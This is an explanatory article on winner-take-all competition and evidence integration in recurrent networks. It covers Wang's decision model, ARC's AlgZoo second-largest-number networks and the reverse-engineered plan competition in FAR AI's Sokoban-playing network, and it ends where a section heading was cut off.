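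Wong and Wang reduced this model in 2006 to two variables, one for each excitatory pool, so the state of the whole network is a point in a plane. The two-unit example with β = 1.5 has the same geometry. Its stable states, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.5), one for each choice, are attractors, meaning that the network returns to them after a small disturbance. It also has a balanced state at (0.12, 0.32), where each unit's input and the inhibition from the other unit leave its activity unchanged. This state is a saddle point. The network returns to it if both activities rise by the same amount, but moves away towards one of the attractors if one rises and the other falls.

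The states that lead back to the saddle form a line that separates the two choices. Near the saddle in this example, the second unit is ahead by exactly 0.2 everywhere on this line. If it is ahead by more than that, the second unit wins. When both units start silent, the difference is zero, so the first unit wins. A stronger input to one unit moves the line so that the unit wins from more starting points.

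The network moves slowly near the saddle, which gives it time to collect evidence. *Neural dynamics implement a flexible decision bound with a fixed firing rate* explains that these dynamics let the network integrate evidence over much longer times than the decay times of its neurons and synapses. Wang's model depends on excitatory synapses whose effect fades in less than 100 milliseconds, yet it can integrate evidence for several hundred milliseconds to over a second.

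A complete model of the experiment must also stay at rest before the dots appear and hold the choice after they disappear. The model in *Choice selective inhibition drives stability and competition in decision circuits* (Roach, Churchland and Engel, 2023) needs eight fixed points (states that the dynamics leave unchanged) to do this. Without a stimulus there are five: a resting state with low activity on both sides, a memory state for each choice, and two saddles that separate the resting state from the memory states. With the stimulus on there are three: the two choices and the saddle between them.

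Brain recordings fit this picture at least roughly. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* reports that activity in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, is like a ball rolling on a surface with a single ridge. The ridge separates the two choices, as the saddle does in Wang's model. Earlier proposals, in which activity ramps up steadily or jumps in steps, do not produce this surface.

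### What noise does near the boundary

Neurons and sensory evidence are both noisy. Near the boundary, the effect of noise on the choice depends on the difference d between the two pools. A simple model is

d ← (1 + ε) · d + g + noise

where g is the difference in evidence that arrives at each step. With g = 0 and no noise, this is the growing difference of MAXNET.

The difference grows at every step, so early evidence is amplified over more steps. With ε = 0.3, evidence from the first step counts about ten times as much as evidence from the tenth. Misleading evidence in a few early steps can therefore carry the state across the boundary, and the network then settles into the wrong choice, which is just as stable as the right one. If the evidence is perfectly balanced, noise determines the choice. Without noise, the network would stay on the boundary indefinitely.

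A smaller ε gives the network more time to average out the noise. If the noise at each step has a standard deviation of σ, summing up all the steps gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

(g/σ) · √((2 + ε)/ε)

For g = 0.3σ and normally distributed noise, the network chooses wrongly in about 20% of cases with ε = 0.3 and about 8% with ε = 0.1. Choices take longer with the smaller ε, because a smaller difference takes longer to grow.

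In the model of Roach and colleagues, each choice has its own group of inhibitory cells, and the wiring of these cells affects the same trade-off. If each group mostly inhibits the excitatory cells for its own choice, the state leaves the saddle more slowly, and decisions are slower and more accurate. If each group mostly inhibits the other side, decisions are faster and less accurate, and on some trials the activity of the two sides diverges before the stimulus begins. If each group inhibits its own side very strongly, the saddle becomes stable and the network fails to decide on hard trials.

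*Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making* notes that people often give early evidence more weight when judging motion, as the model predicts when the difference between its units grows steadily, but that in other tasks they favour late evidence or weigh all the evidence equally. Noise strong enough to push the state back across the boundary would give late evidence more influence.

### Trained networks: what the weights look like

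Designers built competition into the networks described so far. Researchers have also trained recurrent networks on two-way choices without building it in, and then looked for it in the weights.

Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, sorted the units of their trained networks by a selectivity index, which is the difference between a unit's average activity on trials with choice 1 and with choice 2, divided by a measure of its variability. Units that preferred the same choice excited each other strongly, and those that preferred different choices inhibited each other strongly. In a version with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, the groups that preferred different choices interacted mainly through the inhibitory units. Every unit was connected to every other at the start of training, but these groups had fewer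 excitatory connections between them afterward.

Two groups of units that excite themselves and inhibit each other look like winner-take-all, but they could instead be integrating evidence, because the sorted weights look almost the same in both cases. If each group excites itself with weight 0.7 and inhibits the other with weight 0.4, then while both are active, each step multiplies the difference between their activities by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the difference grows until one group falls silent. If the inhibition is 0.3, the factor is exactly 1, so the difference persists and the network keeps a running total of the evidence without selecting a winner.

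Roach and colleagues measured the weights and the effect of changing the inhibition. They trained 150 networks, each with 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory units, to compare two noisy inputs and raise the output for the input with the higher average. Training stopped when a network was right on 85% of trials, which took about 104,000 trials on average.

Going by the average specificity that Roach and colleagues report, excitatory connections within a choice group were about 3.9 times as strong as those between groups. Excitatory units also drove the inhibitory units of their own choice more than twice as strongly as those of the other choice, but the inhibitory units sent their output almost equally to both sides. On average, these networks therefore had strong self-excitation and shared inhibition, as in Wang's model, rather than the direct inhibition of MAXNET. Networks with stronger self-excitation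 tended to have inhibitory units that targeted their own side, while networks with weaker self-excitation tended to have inhibitory units that targeted the rival side (a correlation of 0.53).

To test the role of inhibition, they added a constant input to all the inhibitory units during the stimulus. This slowed the trained networks' decisions, left more trials without a decision and made the choices more accurate. If inhibition mainly drove the competition, the added input should have sped decisions up. So inhibition in these networks mainly kept the self-excitation in check, though the competition also depended on it.

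The inhibitory units' activity depended significantly on the network's choice in 87% of cases, compared with 72% for excitatory units. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* finds that choice preferences also arise in networks with random connections, so these results are weaker evidence for structured competition than they seem.

### Trained networks: where the activity settles

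Looking for fixed points can separate an integrator from a network that selects. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, describes the usual method, which goes back to Sussillo and Barak. If F(h, x) is the network's next state when its current state is h and its input is x, a search looks for states that make

q(h) = ½ · ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

as small as possible. At a fixed point q is zero. The researcher then calculates how small disturbances around that point change from one step to the next. In the two-group example with an inhibition of 0.4, differences grow by a factor of 1.1 and sums shrink by a factor of 0.3, so the balanced state is a saddle. With 0.3, the factors are 1 and 0.4, and the fixed points form a continuous line, called a line attractor, on which each point stands for a different total of evidence.

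Recurrent networks trained by gradient descent often learn a line attractor. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks on a task with two noisy streams of input and a cue indicating which stream to add up. All the standard networks learned line attractors, regardless of the random seed and the scale of the initial weights. According to the paper, earlier work had consistently found the same solution in the version of the task that requires only choosing between two answers.

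Training favours integration here because weighing all the evidence equally (ε = 0) is the most accurate method when the noise is independent from step to step and the network answers at a fixed time. In the noise model above, with g = 0.3σ and 20 steps, an integrator makes errors on about 9% of trials, while a network with ε = 0.3 makes them on about 20%. An integrator's units don't need to compete, because the final readout selects the answer by whether the total is positive or negative.

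The line is not the only possible solution. The same paper also obtained networks that solved the task differently, including one with unstable fixed points around which the activity oscillated. That network did not use these points, at least directly, to remember the accumulated evidence. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) found another solution in networks whose recurrent weight matrix was restricted to rank two. The networks received a "go" or "no-go" signal and had to report it after a short delay. During training they developed two "ghost points", one for each signal, where the activity almost stops although there is no fixed point. Since the network had to hold its answer for only 100 milliseconds, the activity could drift slowly and did not need a stable state.

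Two competing stable states did appear in networks that Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained for the preprint *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*. The networks had 250 ReLU units and learned a similar task, with two streams, a cue, a delay and then a decision. Some learned by supervised learning, which supplies the right output at every step, and others by reinforcement learning, which supplies only rewards. All of them trained until they were right 95% of the time.

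In the networks trained with rewards, the activity moved along a continuous surface while the stimulus was on, and its position on the surface depended on the evidence. At the decision stage it moved to one of two stable fixed points. Integration and selection therefore took place one after the other in the same network. Accuracy stayed at 50%, the level of guessing, until the two decision states appeared, at about the same time as two groups of units that preferred opposite answers. When Kononov and colleagues sorted the weights of a trained network by group, they found excitation within each group and inhibition between them. (A later section describes inhibition between competing plans in a network that plays Sokoban.)

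The two ways of training differed mainly in how the networks represented the evidence. If the stimulus stayed on, supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, while reward-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. A wider spread of initial weights made the oscillations more common in the reward-trained networks but had almost no effect in the supervised ones. The survey's claim that networks trained on the same task have equivalent fixed points, even when their weights differ widely, may therefore hold only for networks trained in similar ways.

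This preprint gives weak evidence for winner-take-all wiring, because the sorted weight matrix comes from a single network. Kononov and colleagues also didn't interfere with the dynamics, so the link between the two decision states and accuracy is a correlation. A direct test would be to remove the inhibition between the two groups and check whether the network still chooses correctly.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network's units inhibit each other. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained a recurrent network with rewards to judge noisy stimuli. It learned to trade speed for accuracy and to change its mind when new evidence arrived, and its internal activity suggested mechanisms similar to those in monkeys. An integrator that answers when its running total reaches a threshold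 would also trade speed for accuracy, since a higher threshold takes longer to reach and averages out more noise. Its total can also change sign, which would look like a change of mind.

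## Small recurrent networks trained to find the second-largest number

When a recurrent network has only a few hundred weights, researchers can look in the weights for how it compares numbers, instead of inferring this from its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo in January 2026 to encourage such analysis. AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

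For a network that reads a list in order, finding the second-largest number is harder than finding the largest. In [3, 7, 2, 5], the 3 is the largest until the 7 arrives, then the second-largest until the 5 replaces it. The network has to store the two largest numbers so far and the position of the second-largest, and update their ranking as new numbers arrive.

All the networks in this family have one layer of ReLU units. With x for the number just read and h for the list of unit activities, which starts at zero, each step computes

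h ← ReLU(W_hh · h + W_hi · x)

The three weight matrices stay the same at every step. After the last number, the network multiplies h by W_oh to get one logit per position, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ARC analysed three of the trained networks and built a better version of each by hand.

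| Units | Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

### Two numbers and ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the smallest network only has to compare two numbers. In ARC's handmade version every weight is +1 or −1. If a and b are the activities of the two units, each step computes both new values from the old ones:

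a ← ReLU(x − a + b)

b ← ReLU(−x + a − b)

At the end, the logit for the first position is a − b and the logit for the second is b − a.

| List | a, b after the first number | a, b after the second number | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | first |
| (5, 3) | 5, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | second |

After the first step, a − b equals the first number, x₀. If x₀ is positive, it is stored in a, and if it is negative, its absolute value is stored in b. The second step subtracts x₀ from the second number, x₁, so a ends at ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and b at ReLU(x₀ − x₁). This pairwise comparison is exact for any two different numbers. Each unit lowers its own activity and raises the other's, so the recurrent weights have the opposite signs to mutual inhibition.

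### One error in 13,000

ARC found the same pattern of signs in the trained network, after rescaling its units so that the input weights were +1 and −1. The sizes of the other weights differ from the handmade ones. If the first number is positive, the two units end at

a = ReLU(x₁ − p · x₀) and b = ReLU(q · x₀ − x₁)

with p at most 1 and q at least 1. When x₁ is well above x₀, only a is active, and when it is well below, only b is. Either way the answer is right. When the two numbers are close, both units are active and the answer depends on how exactly their contributions balance.

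Suppose p is 0.8, q is 1.201 and the output weights are all +1 or −1. With both units active, the logit of the second position minus the logit of the first is proportional to 2.001 · x₀ − 2 · x₁. This difference should change sign where the two numbers are equal, but it does so where x₁ is 1.0005 times x₀. On the list (5, 5.002), a is 1.002 and b is 1.003, so the network wrongly answers "second", although the 5 in first place is smaller. If q were exactly 1.2, this error would disappear. Training therefore only needs to find weights whose errors cancel, not the weights of the handmade version.

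In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048. None of the networks in this family has a constant term, so multiplying both inputs by the same positive factor never changes the answer. Whether the answer is right therefore depends only on the direction of the point (x₀, x₁), and all directions are equally likely for independent normal inputs. The network's boundary differs from the true one, x₀ = x₁, by an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. Counting both ends of the line, the wrong answers cover 1/2,048 radians out of 2π, or about one input in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to this.

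The network for three numbers has four units and 32 weights. ARC analysed it in roughly the same way, but it has so many more combinations of active and inactive units that checking them one at a time would no longer count as an explanation. ARC instead used approximate symmetries among the weights to treat several combinations together. The resulting handmade network gets about one list in 10,000 wrong, compared with about one in 67 for the trained network.

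### Two neurons that keep a running maximum

The largest of the three networks reads ten numbers, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. It has 16 neurons, which ARC numbers from 0 to 15. Each neuron's ReLU can be active or inactive at each of the ten steps, which gives 160 on/off states and far too many combinations to check. ARC instead looked for small groups of neurons that receive almost no input from the others.

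Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. Rounded to whole numbers, their weights give

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum n₂ + n₄ is always the running maximum, meaning the largest number so far, or zero if every number so far is negative. At the start, both neurons and the running maximum are zero. If the sum equals the running maximum M before the network reads a new number x, then neuron 2 becomes M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M), which is the amount by which x exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. Their new sum is the larger of x and M, which is the new running maximum, so by induction the sum is correct after every step.

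| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Neuron 2 always holds the running maximum from before the latest number. Neuron 4 compares this maximum with the latest number and is active only when the latest number is larger. No unit represents an item, unlike in the winner-take-all networks of the previous section. Instead, the network compares the running maximum with one new number at a time.

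### Maxima that leave one number out

Neurons 6 and 7 take their recurrent input almost entirely from neurons 2 and 4:

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the new number x falls below the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same using only neuron 2, which lags by a step, so the maximum it uses leaves out the number just before x. Adding x to neuron 7's activity gives the maximum of the whole list so far, including x. Adding x to neuron 6's activity gives the maximum of the same list without the number just before x.

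Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest, by combining all four of these neurons:

n₁ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

We write y for the number read one step earlier. Before the update, n₂ + n₄ is the running maximum and n₇ is the running maximum minus y, so n₂ + n₄ − n₇ is y. Neuron 6 holds m − y, where m is a maximum that leaves out the number before y. Adding y gives m, which the ReLU compares with the new number x.

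| Number read | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After the last number, adding 5 to each entry in the bottom row gives 7 for the whole list, 7 for the list without the 2, and 5 for the list without the 7. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest value. A full set of leave-one-out maxima therefore identifies the largest number and gives the second-largest value.

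The step that produced neuron 1 can be repeated. A new neuron that takes n₂ + n₄ − n₇ − x plus the activity of neuron 1 would leave out the number three places back, the next would leave out the number four places back, and so on. With this pattern, twelve neurons could hold all ten leave-one-out maxima for a list of ten. ARC's handmade network, which has 22 neurons, forms all ten maxima and is right on 99% of lists.

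The maxima can't be the whole solution, though, because they don't contain the position of the second-largest number. The lists [7, 5, 2, 3] and [7, 2, 5, 3] have the same four leave-one-out maxima (5, 7, 7 and 7), but the second-largest number is second in the first list and third in the other. The other neurons have to supply the position. The maxima also start from zero, so they don't record the second-largest value when it is negative. This happens in about 1.1% of lists of ten, those with fewer than two positive numbers, and may account for much of the handmade network's remaining error.

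The trained network is arguably more interesting than the handmade one, but ARC explains much less of it. The five neurons above have few strong connections, but most of the other eleven connect densely to one another. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its handmade version. The trained weights are also only approximately 1, −1 and 0, and the resulting errors grow along the chain. Errors in all four neurons that feed neuron 1 affect its output, and any neuron further along would also be affected by the errors in neuron 1.

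### Estimating accuracy from the weights

ARC counts a description like this one as an explanation only if someone can use it to calculate the network's accuracy from the weights. ARC calls such a calculation a mechanistic estimate. People usually measure accuracy by running the network on random lists and counting the right answers, which requires no understanding of how the network works. A mechanistic estimate has to give a reason for the accuracy. It should be close to the true accuracy, but unlike the compact proofs for the Max-of-K transformers, it doesn't have to guarantee anything.

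ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling suggests that the network outputs 1 on almost all inputs. A mechanistic estimator that starts with an estimated average of 0, and has no structural reason to revise it, accounts for the hundred checked inputs but keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can give the right answer.

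ARC judges these estimates in two ways. In the simpler one, an estimate passes if its squared error is no larger, on average, than that of random sampling with the same amount of computing. This is a demanding standard for the 432-weight network because sampling it takes so little computing. One run on a list of ten takes about 2,900 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 2.9 million, and they typically give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A method could also get the right figure for one network by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and averaging the error over many noisy copies, much as Wu did with his max-of-k transformer.

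The second way, surprise accounting, is stricter. It counts in bits how many coincidences are left unexplained, including any that the explanation itself had to check. For the ten-weight network, ARC counts 40 bits: 14 for the signs of the weights and the sizes of the four recurrent ones, 4 for comparing coefficients in the regions where only one unit is active, and 22 for the two near-equalities of one part in 2,048. ARC then compares this total with how strongly training selected for such a network. A selection of 40 bits is like picking the best of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, random candidates. If the unexplained coincidences amount to no more bits than the selection, nothing is left to explain. ARC thinks the two plausibly match here, though it hasn't directly measured how much selection the training did.

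The ten-weight network passes both tests. A handful of operations gives its error rate, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. For the 32-weight network, ARC's estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but it is less sure of this. ARC has no adequate estimate for the 432-weight network and would consider one that matched sampling a major research breakthrough.

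How much this failure matters depends on what one wants to explain. The weights are enough to show that the network compares numbers, because neurons 4 and 7 subtract the running maximum and the new number from each other. This comparison doesn't explain the network's accuracy. A network could keep a perfect running maximum and still give wrong answers because it loses track of positions, and this network's errors, on 4.7% of lists, depend on the dense part, which nobody has worked out.

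Sampling is hardest to beat when errors are common, as they are in these networks, but ARC is mainly interested in events too rare to sample. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a bad outcome that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately with about 3 million runs in total. ARC studies the small networks as practice for problems of that kind.

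ARC also argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is less certain, because a language model might find the second-largest number with attention heads that are easier to interpret. The Max-of-K transformers have about twenty times as many weights as this recurrent network, yet their algorithm can be described in a few sentences. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand when it applies the same weights ten times in a row, as this one does.

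### What readers found

ARC also posted AlgZoo on the forum LessWrong, where several readers tried to explain the 432-weight network in the comments. Their analyses are informal and unreviewed, and they rely mostly on observing activations instead of deriving them from the weights.

One commenter on the Alignment Research Center post looked at the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the recurrent weights. He or she found that a simple formula predicts it well:

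a(δ) · M + b(δ) · max(S, 0)

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and δ is how long ago M arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% for some subsets. An exact leave-one-out neuron is a special case, with a = 0 and b = 1 at the δ where it leaves out the maximum, and a = 1 and b = 0 at every other δ. The fit therefore agrees with ARC's derivation and extends it to neuron 8. But the commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce the coefficients, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

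To answer that question, Martin Keane sorted most of the neurons into groups that he calls comparators, wave neurons and bridge neurons, and treated neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases. Neuron 7 is the clearest comparator, since it compares each new number with the running maximum almost exactly as one would predict from ARC's weights. Almost every ablation reduced accuracy dramatically, so no small group of neurons does the task alone. When he set all the numbers except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its usual errors must therefore come from the other eight numbers, which shouldn't affect the result.

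According to Keane, the network stores positions in a rotating state. In an idealised version, this state is like a clock hand that turns 36 degrees at every step. When a large number arrives, it sets the hand to a fixed starting angle. After the last number, the hand's angle shows how many steps ago the large number arrived, and therefore its position. In the trained network, the hand is a vector in the space of neuron activities. Its length changes as it turns, and the output weights convert its angle into logits.

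A single angle isn't enough, because the network also has to track which of the two largest numbers is larger. For example, suppose one list is zero except for a 7 in the second position and a 5 in the sixth, and another list has the two swapped. The correct answer is "sixth" for the first list and "second" for the other. Keane found that the main rotation has nearly the same shape in both cases, and that a shift about a quarter of its size determines the answer. When the largest number comes before the second-largest, the shift lowers the logit of the earlier position and raises that of the later one. When it comes after, the shift has the opposite effect.

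The order also changes how the network gets from the second of the two numbers to its answer. Keane worked out which ReLUs stay active after each number arrives. While that pattern holds, every step is linear, so he could multiply the remaining steps into one matrix. He then calculated the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue), which shows whether activity along the dominant direction grows or shrinks.

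| Order of arrival | Spectral radius | Share of logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Largest first, then second-largest | 0.76 to 1.05 | 94–98%, by three directions |
| Second-largest first, then largest | 1.37 to 2.91 | 87–93%, by one direction |

Activity therefore stays about the same or fades when the largest number comes first, and grows when it comes last. This is probably because a late maximum switches off all the comparators at once, as Keane observed, while a smaller late number leaves some of them active in a pattern that depends on how long ago the maximum arrived.

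Another participant asked Keane to turn his account into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane replied that he was getting close and posted code that computes the final state from the known patterns of active ReLUs. However, his method treats a list as two numbers with zeros everywhere else, and the network makes no errors on such lists. An estimate of the real accuracy would also have to include the effect of the other eight numbers.

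### Later attempts

The challenge was still open in 2026 when Jacob Hilton, who wrote the AlgZoo post, looked back over the preceding six months. He recalled no specific work on these networks outside the comments, called the progress in the comments "fairly marginal", and thought researchers were not much closer to meeting the challenge. None of the later posts listed on ARC's website follows up on AlgZoo.

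ARC's newer work applies the same standard to other networks, mainly random MLPs, which are feedforward networks with random weights. ARC reports estimates for these networks that are competitive with sampling, and it has opened a public contest on the problem with AIcrowd. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the methods that most improve the understanding of random MLPs can win $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. For trained networks, one ARC researcher describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it and give it as advice to the program that makes the estimate.

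The AlgZoo networks are difficult because they are trained and recurrent, unlike random MLPs. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so patterns such as a running maximum or a rotating state can build up over time. An estimate that treats the steps as independent would miss these patterns.

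## Competing plans in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

The AlgZoo networks compare numbers in their input. In a puzzle game the options are routes, which a network has to construct before it can compare them. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

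Researchers at FAR AI trained a recurrent network on this game for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). The network's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). "Model-free" means that the network learned from rewards alone, without a simulator of the game or a search procedure. It got 10 points for solving a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off one and −0.1 for every step (−0.01 in the 2019 paper). After two billion steps on 900,000 levels, it solved 99.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, 76.6% of medium ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

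In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) worked out part of the network's algorithm from its weights. The network has 1.28 million weights, about 3,000 times as many as the largest AlgZoo network that ARC analysed.

### Nine layers per move

The board is a 10 × 10 grid whose outer ring is always wall. The network's state consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. A channel is a grid of numbers with one entry per square of the board. The network updates channels with kernels, small tables of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. Each kernel covers a 3 × 3 patch, so information moves at most one square per layer.

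The three layers run in order three times per move, and each round is called a tick. The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick, which gives the network nine layers of computation per move. The state also carries over between moves, so a plan can keep growing while the agent walks.

Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent layer in which gates control what enters and leaves its memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gate with its average, the solve rate fell by less than 3%, and when they did the same to the stored memory at the start of each move, it fell by about 21%. Doing this to any of the other gates left the network unable to solve a single level. They therefore simplified the update of a channel's activation h to

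h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant, the gates i and o range from −1 to 1, and j ranges from 0 to 1. Each gate receives a weighted sum of the channels in the layer below and of the layer's own channels at the previous tick. If that sum pushes j to zero, nothing new enters the channel.

When the network gets six extra steps to process the starting position before it has to move, it solves 81.3% of medium levels instead of 76.6%, and 49.7% of hard levels instead of 42.8%. The agent also gains processing time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a level before it touches a box.

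### Path channels

Most of the channels hold planned moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues call these path channels. In a "box-down" channel, a high activation at a square means that a box at that square will be pushed down. There are similar channels for up, left and right, and for the agent's own moves. If a box has to go down two squares and then right three, the box-down channels are active at the first two squares of the route and the box-right channels at the next three.

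They count 59 such channels. By their list, 20 hold box pushes in one direction, 10 hold the agent's moves, and 29 mix several directions. The remaining 37 include channels that mark targets and boxes, channels that hold only the next move, and 21 that they could not interpret.

"High activation" is a simplification. Some channels mark a planned push with a negative value, and many are shifted by a square or two from the board, so the team had to find each channel's sign and shift to see the routes. Even then the match is loose. A linear formula that uses the agent's future moves and the current board predicts the box channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for a formula that uses only the board.

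A box may have to pass through the same square twice in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which cover roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. If a box will go right from a square now and down from it later, the short-term channel for "right" holds the first push and the long-term channel for "down" holds the second.

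To turn a box's route into a move, the network copies each planned push to the square where the agent must stand. For example, it copies a box-down activation one square up into an agent-down channel. Further channels extract the agent's next move from its route and spread it over the whole grid, where the output layers read it.

### Routes grow from both ends

The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the box-down channel is active at a square, a forward kernel activates it at the square below, where the box would land. A backward kernel activates it at the square above, because a push down from there would bring the box to the first square. These kernels encode what a push does, which is the rule a planner needs. Other, weaker kernels add turns, for example from a stretch of box-down into a stretch of box-right.

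The kernels for straight stretches are much stronger than those for turns, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activation, and the same kernels that extend a route spread these negative values along it. This removes the route's last few squares and lets another route grow instead.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20 × 20 level. Working backwards from the target, the network reached a square where the route could go straight on or turn. The straight continuation had the stronger activation and suppressed the turn, but it led to a dead end. The wall there produced negative activation, which spread back along the route and weakened the straight continuation until the turn won. When they forced the activation at the dead end to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

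They repeated this intervention on cases from 512 levels in which a planned push lost more than half its activation in a single step and was next to a square with negative activation. Making the negative value positive stopped the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other causes of negative values in short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

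### How one direction wins

A box can often reach a target by more than one route. Suppose it can go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes start at the box's square, so the box-down and box-right channels are both active there, but the agent can push the box in only one direction first.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the short-term box channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square. On average, the kernels between these channels have positive weights from a direction to itself and negative weights to the other directions. These weights act on all four gates and apply to input from both the layer below and the same layer at the previous tick. Each gate therefore receives roughly one direction's activation minus the others', and its steep curve turns a small difference into a large one.

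A small model shows the effect. Let d and r be the activations of "down" and "right" at the box's square, and update them together at every tick:

d ← σ(5d − 5r) and r ← σ(5r − 5d)

Here σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that keeps j between 0 and 1, and the weight of 5 is made up for illustration. If we delete the weights between the two directions, the updates become d ← σ(5d) and r ← σ(5r).

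| Tick | Down | Right | Down, weights deleted | Right, weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the inhibition, a lead of 0.1 grows until only "down" is active. If the inhibition is removed, both directions stay active because each excites itself. The winner's activity ends near 1 whatever its starting lead was, unlike in MAXNET, where the winner's activity shrinks as it competes.

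The team tested this on the real network, using a level with two equally good routes. Both routes had similar activation at first, but the slightly stronger one switched the other off within the next two steps. When the team set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In a similar example, the competition at the box's square ended four ticks after both routes had appeared. The extension kernels then carry the result along the rest of the route, so the decision at one square determines the whole path.

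In the trained network, the self-excitation is stronger for "down" than for "right", so "down" wins the exact ties that would stall a symmetrical competition. This bias in the weights also steers the network toward some routes for reasons unrelated to the level.

The long-term channels stay out of the competition, so the network can store a later push there while inhibition delays it in the short-term channels. In one case the team traced, a box had to go right from a square first and down from it later. The short-term channel for "right" drove the j gate of a short-term "down" channel towards zero. A long-term channel was already sending the plan to go down, but the closed gate kept it out. Once the agent had pushed the box right, the inhibition stopped, the gate opened and the later push moved into the short-term channel.

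The directions also compete just before the output, where the agent channels for each direction reduce the activation of the next-move channels for the other three.

### When the competition appears in training

The team measured the same weights in copies of the network saved at different stages of training. For the first 10 million steps, the self-connections and the connections between directions were near zero. Between 10 and 19 million steps, the self-connections became positive and the connections between directions became negative, and this pattern lasted for the rest of the two billion training steps. By the end, the average self-connection was about 0.5 and the average inhibition was about 0.2.

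Their summary measure makes the change look more sudden than it may have been. It is

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average self-connection and "cross" the average connection between directions. The result is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are. A jump from −1 to +1 therefore dates the change of sign, not the point at which the inhibition became strong enough to decide anything.

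The final averages are also hard to relate to the simple recurrent networks of the earlier section. With a self-excitation of 0.5 and an inhibition of 0.2, the update rule for those networks would shrink the difference between two units by 30% per step. The mismatch is probably because each direction in this network has several channels that act through several gates. Still, the averages alone don't prove that the competition amplifies anything, and the test with the deleted kernels is better evidence.

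### Does the network use its path channels?

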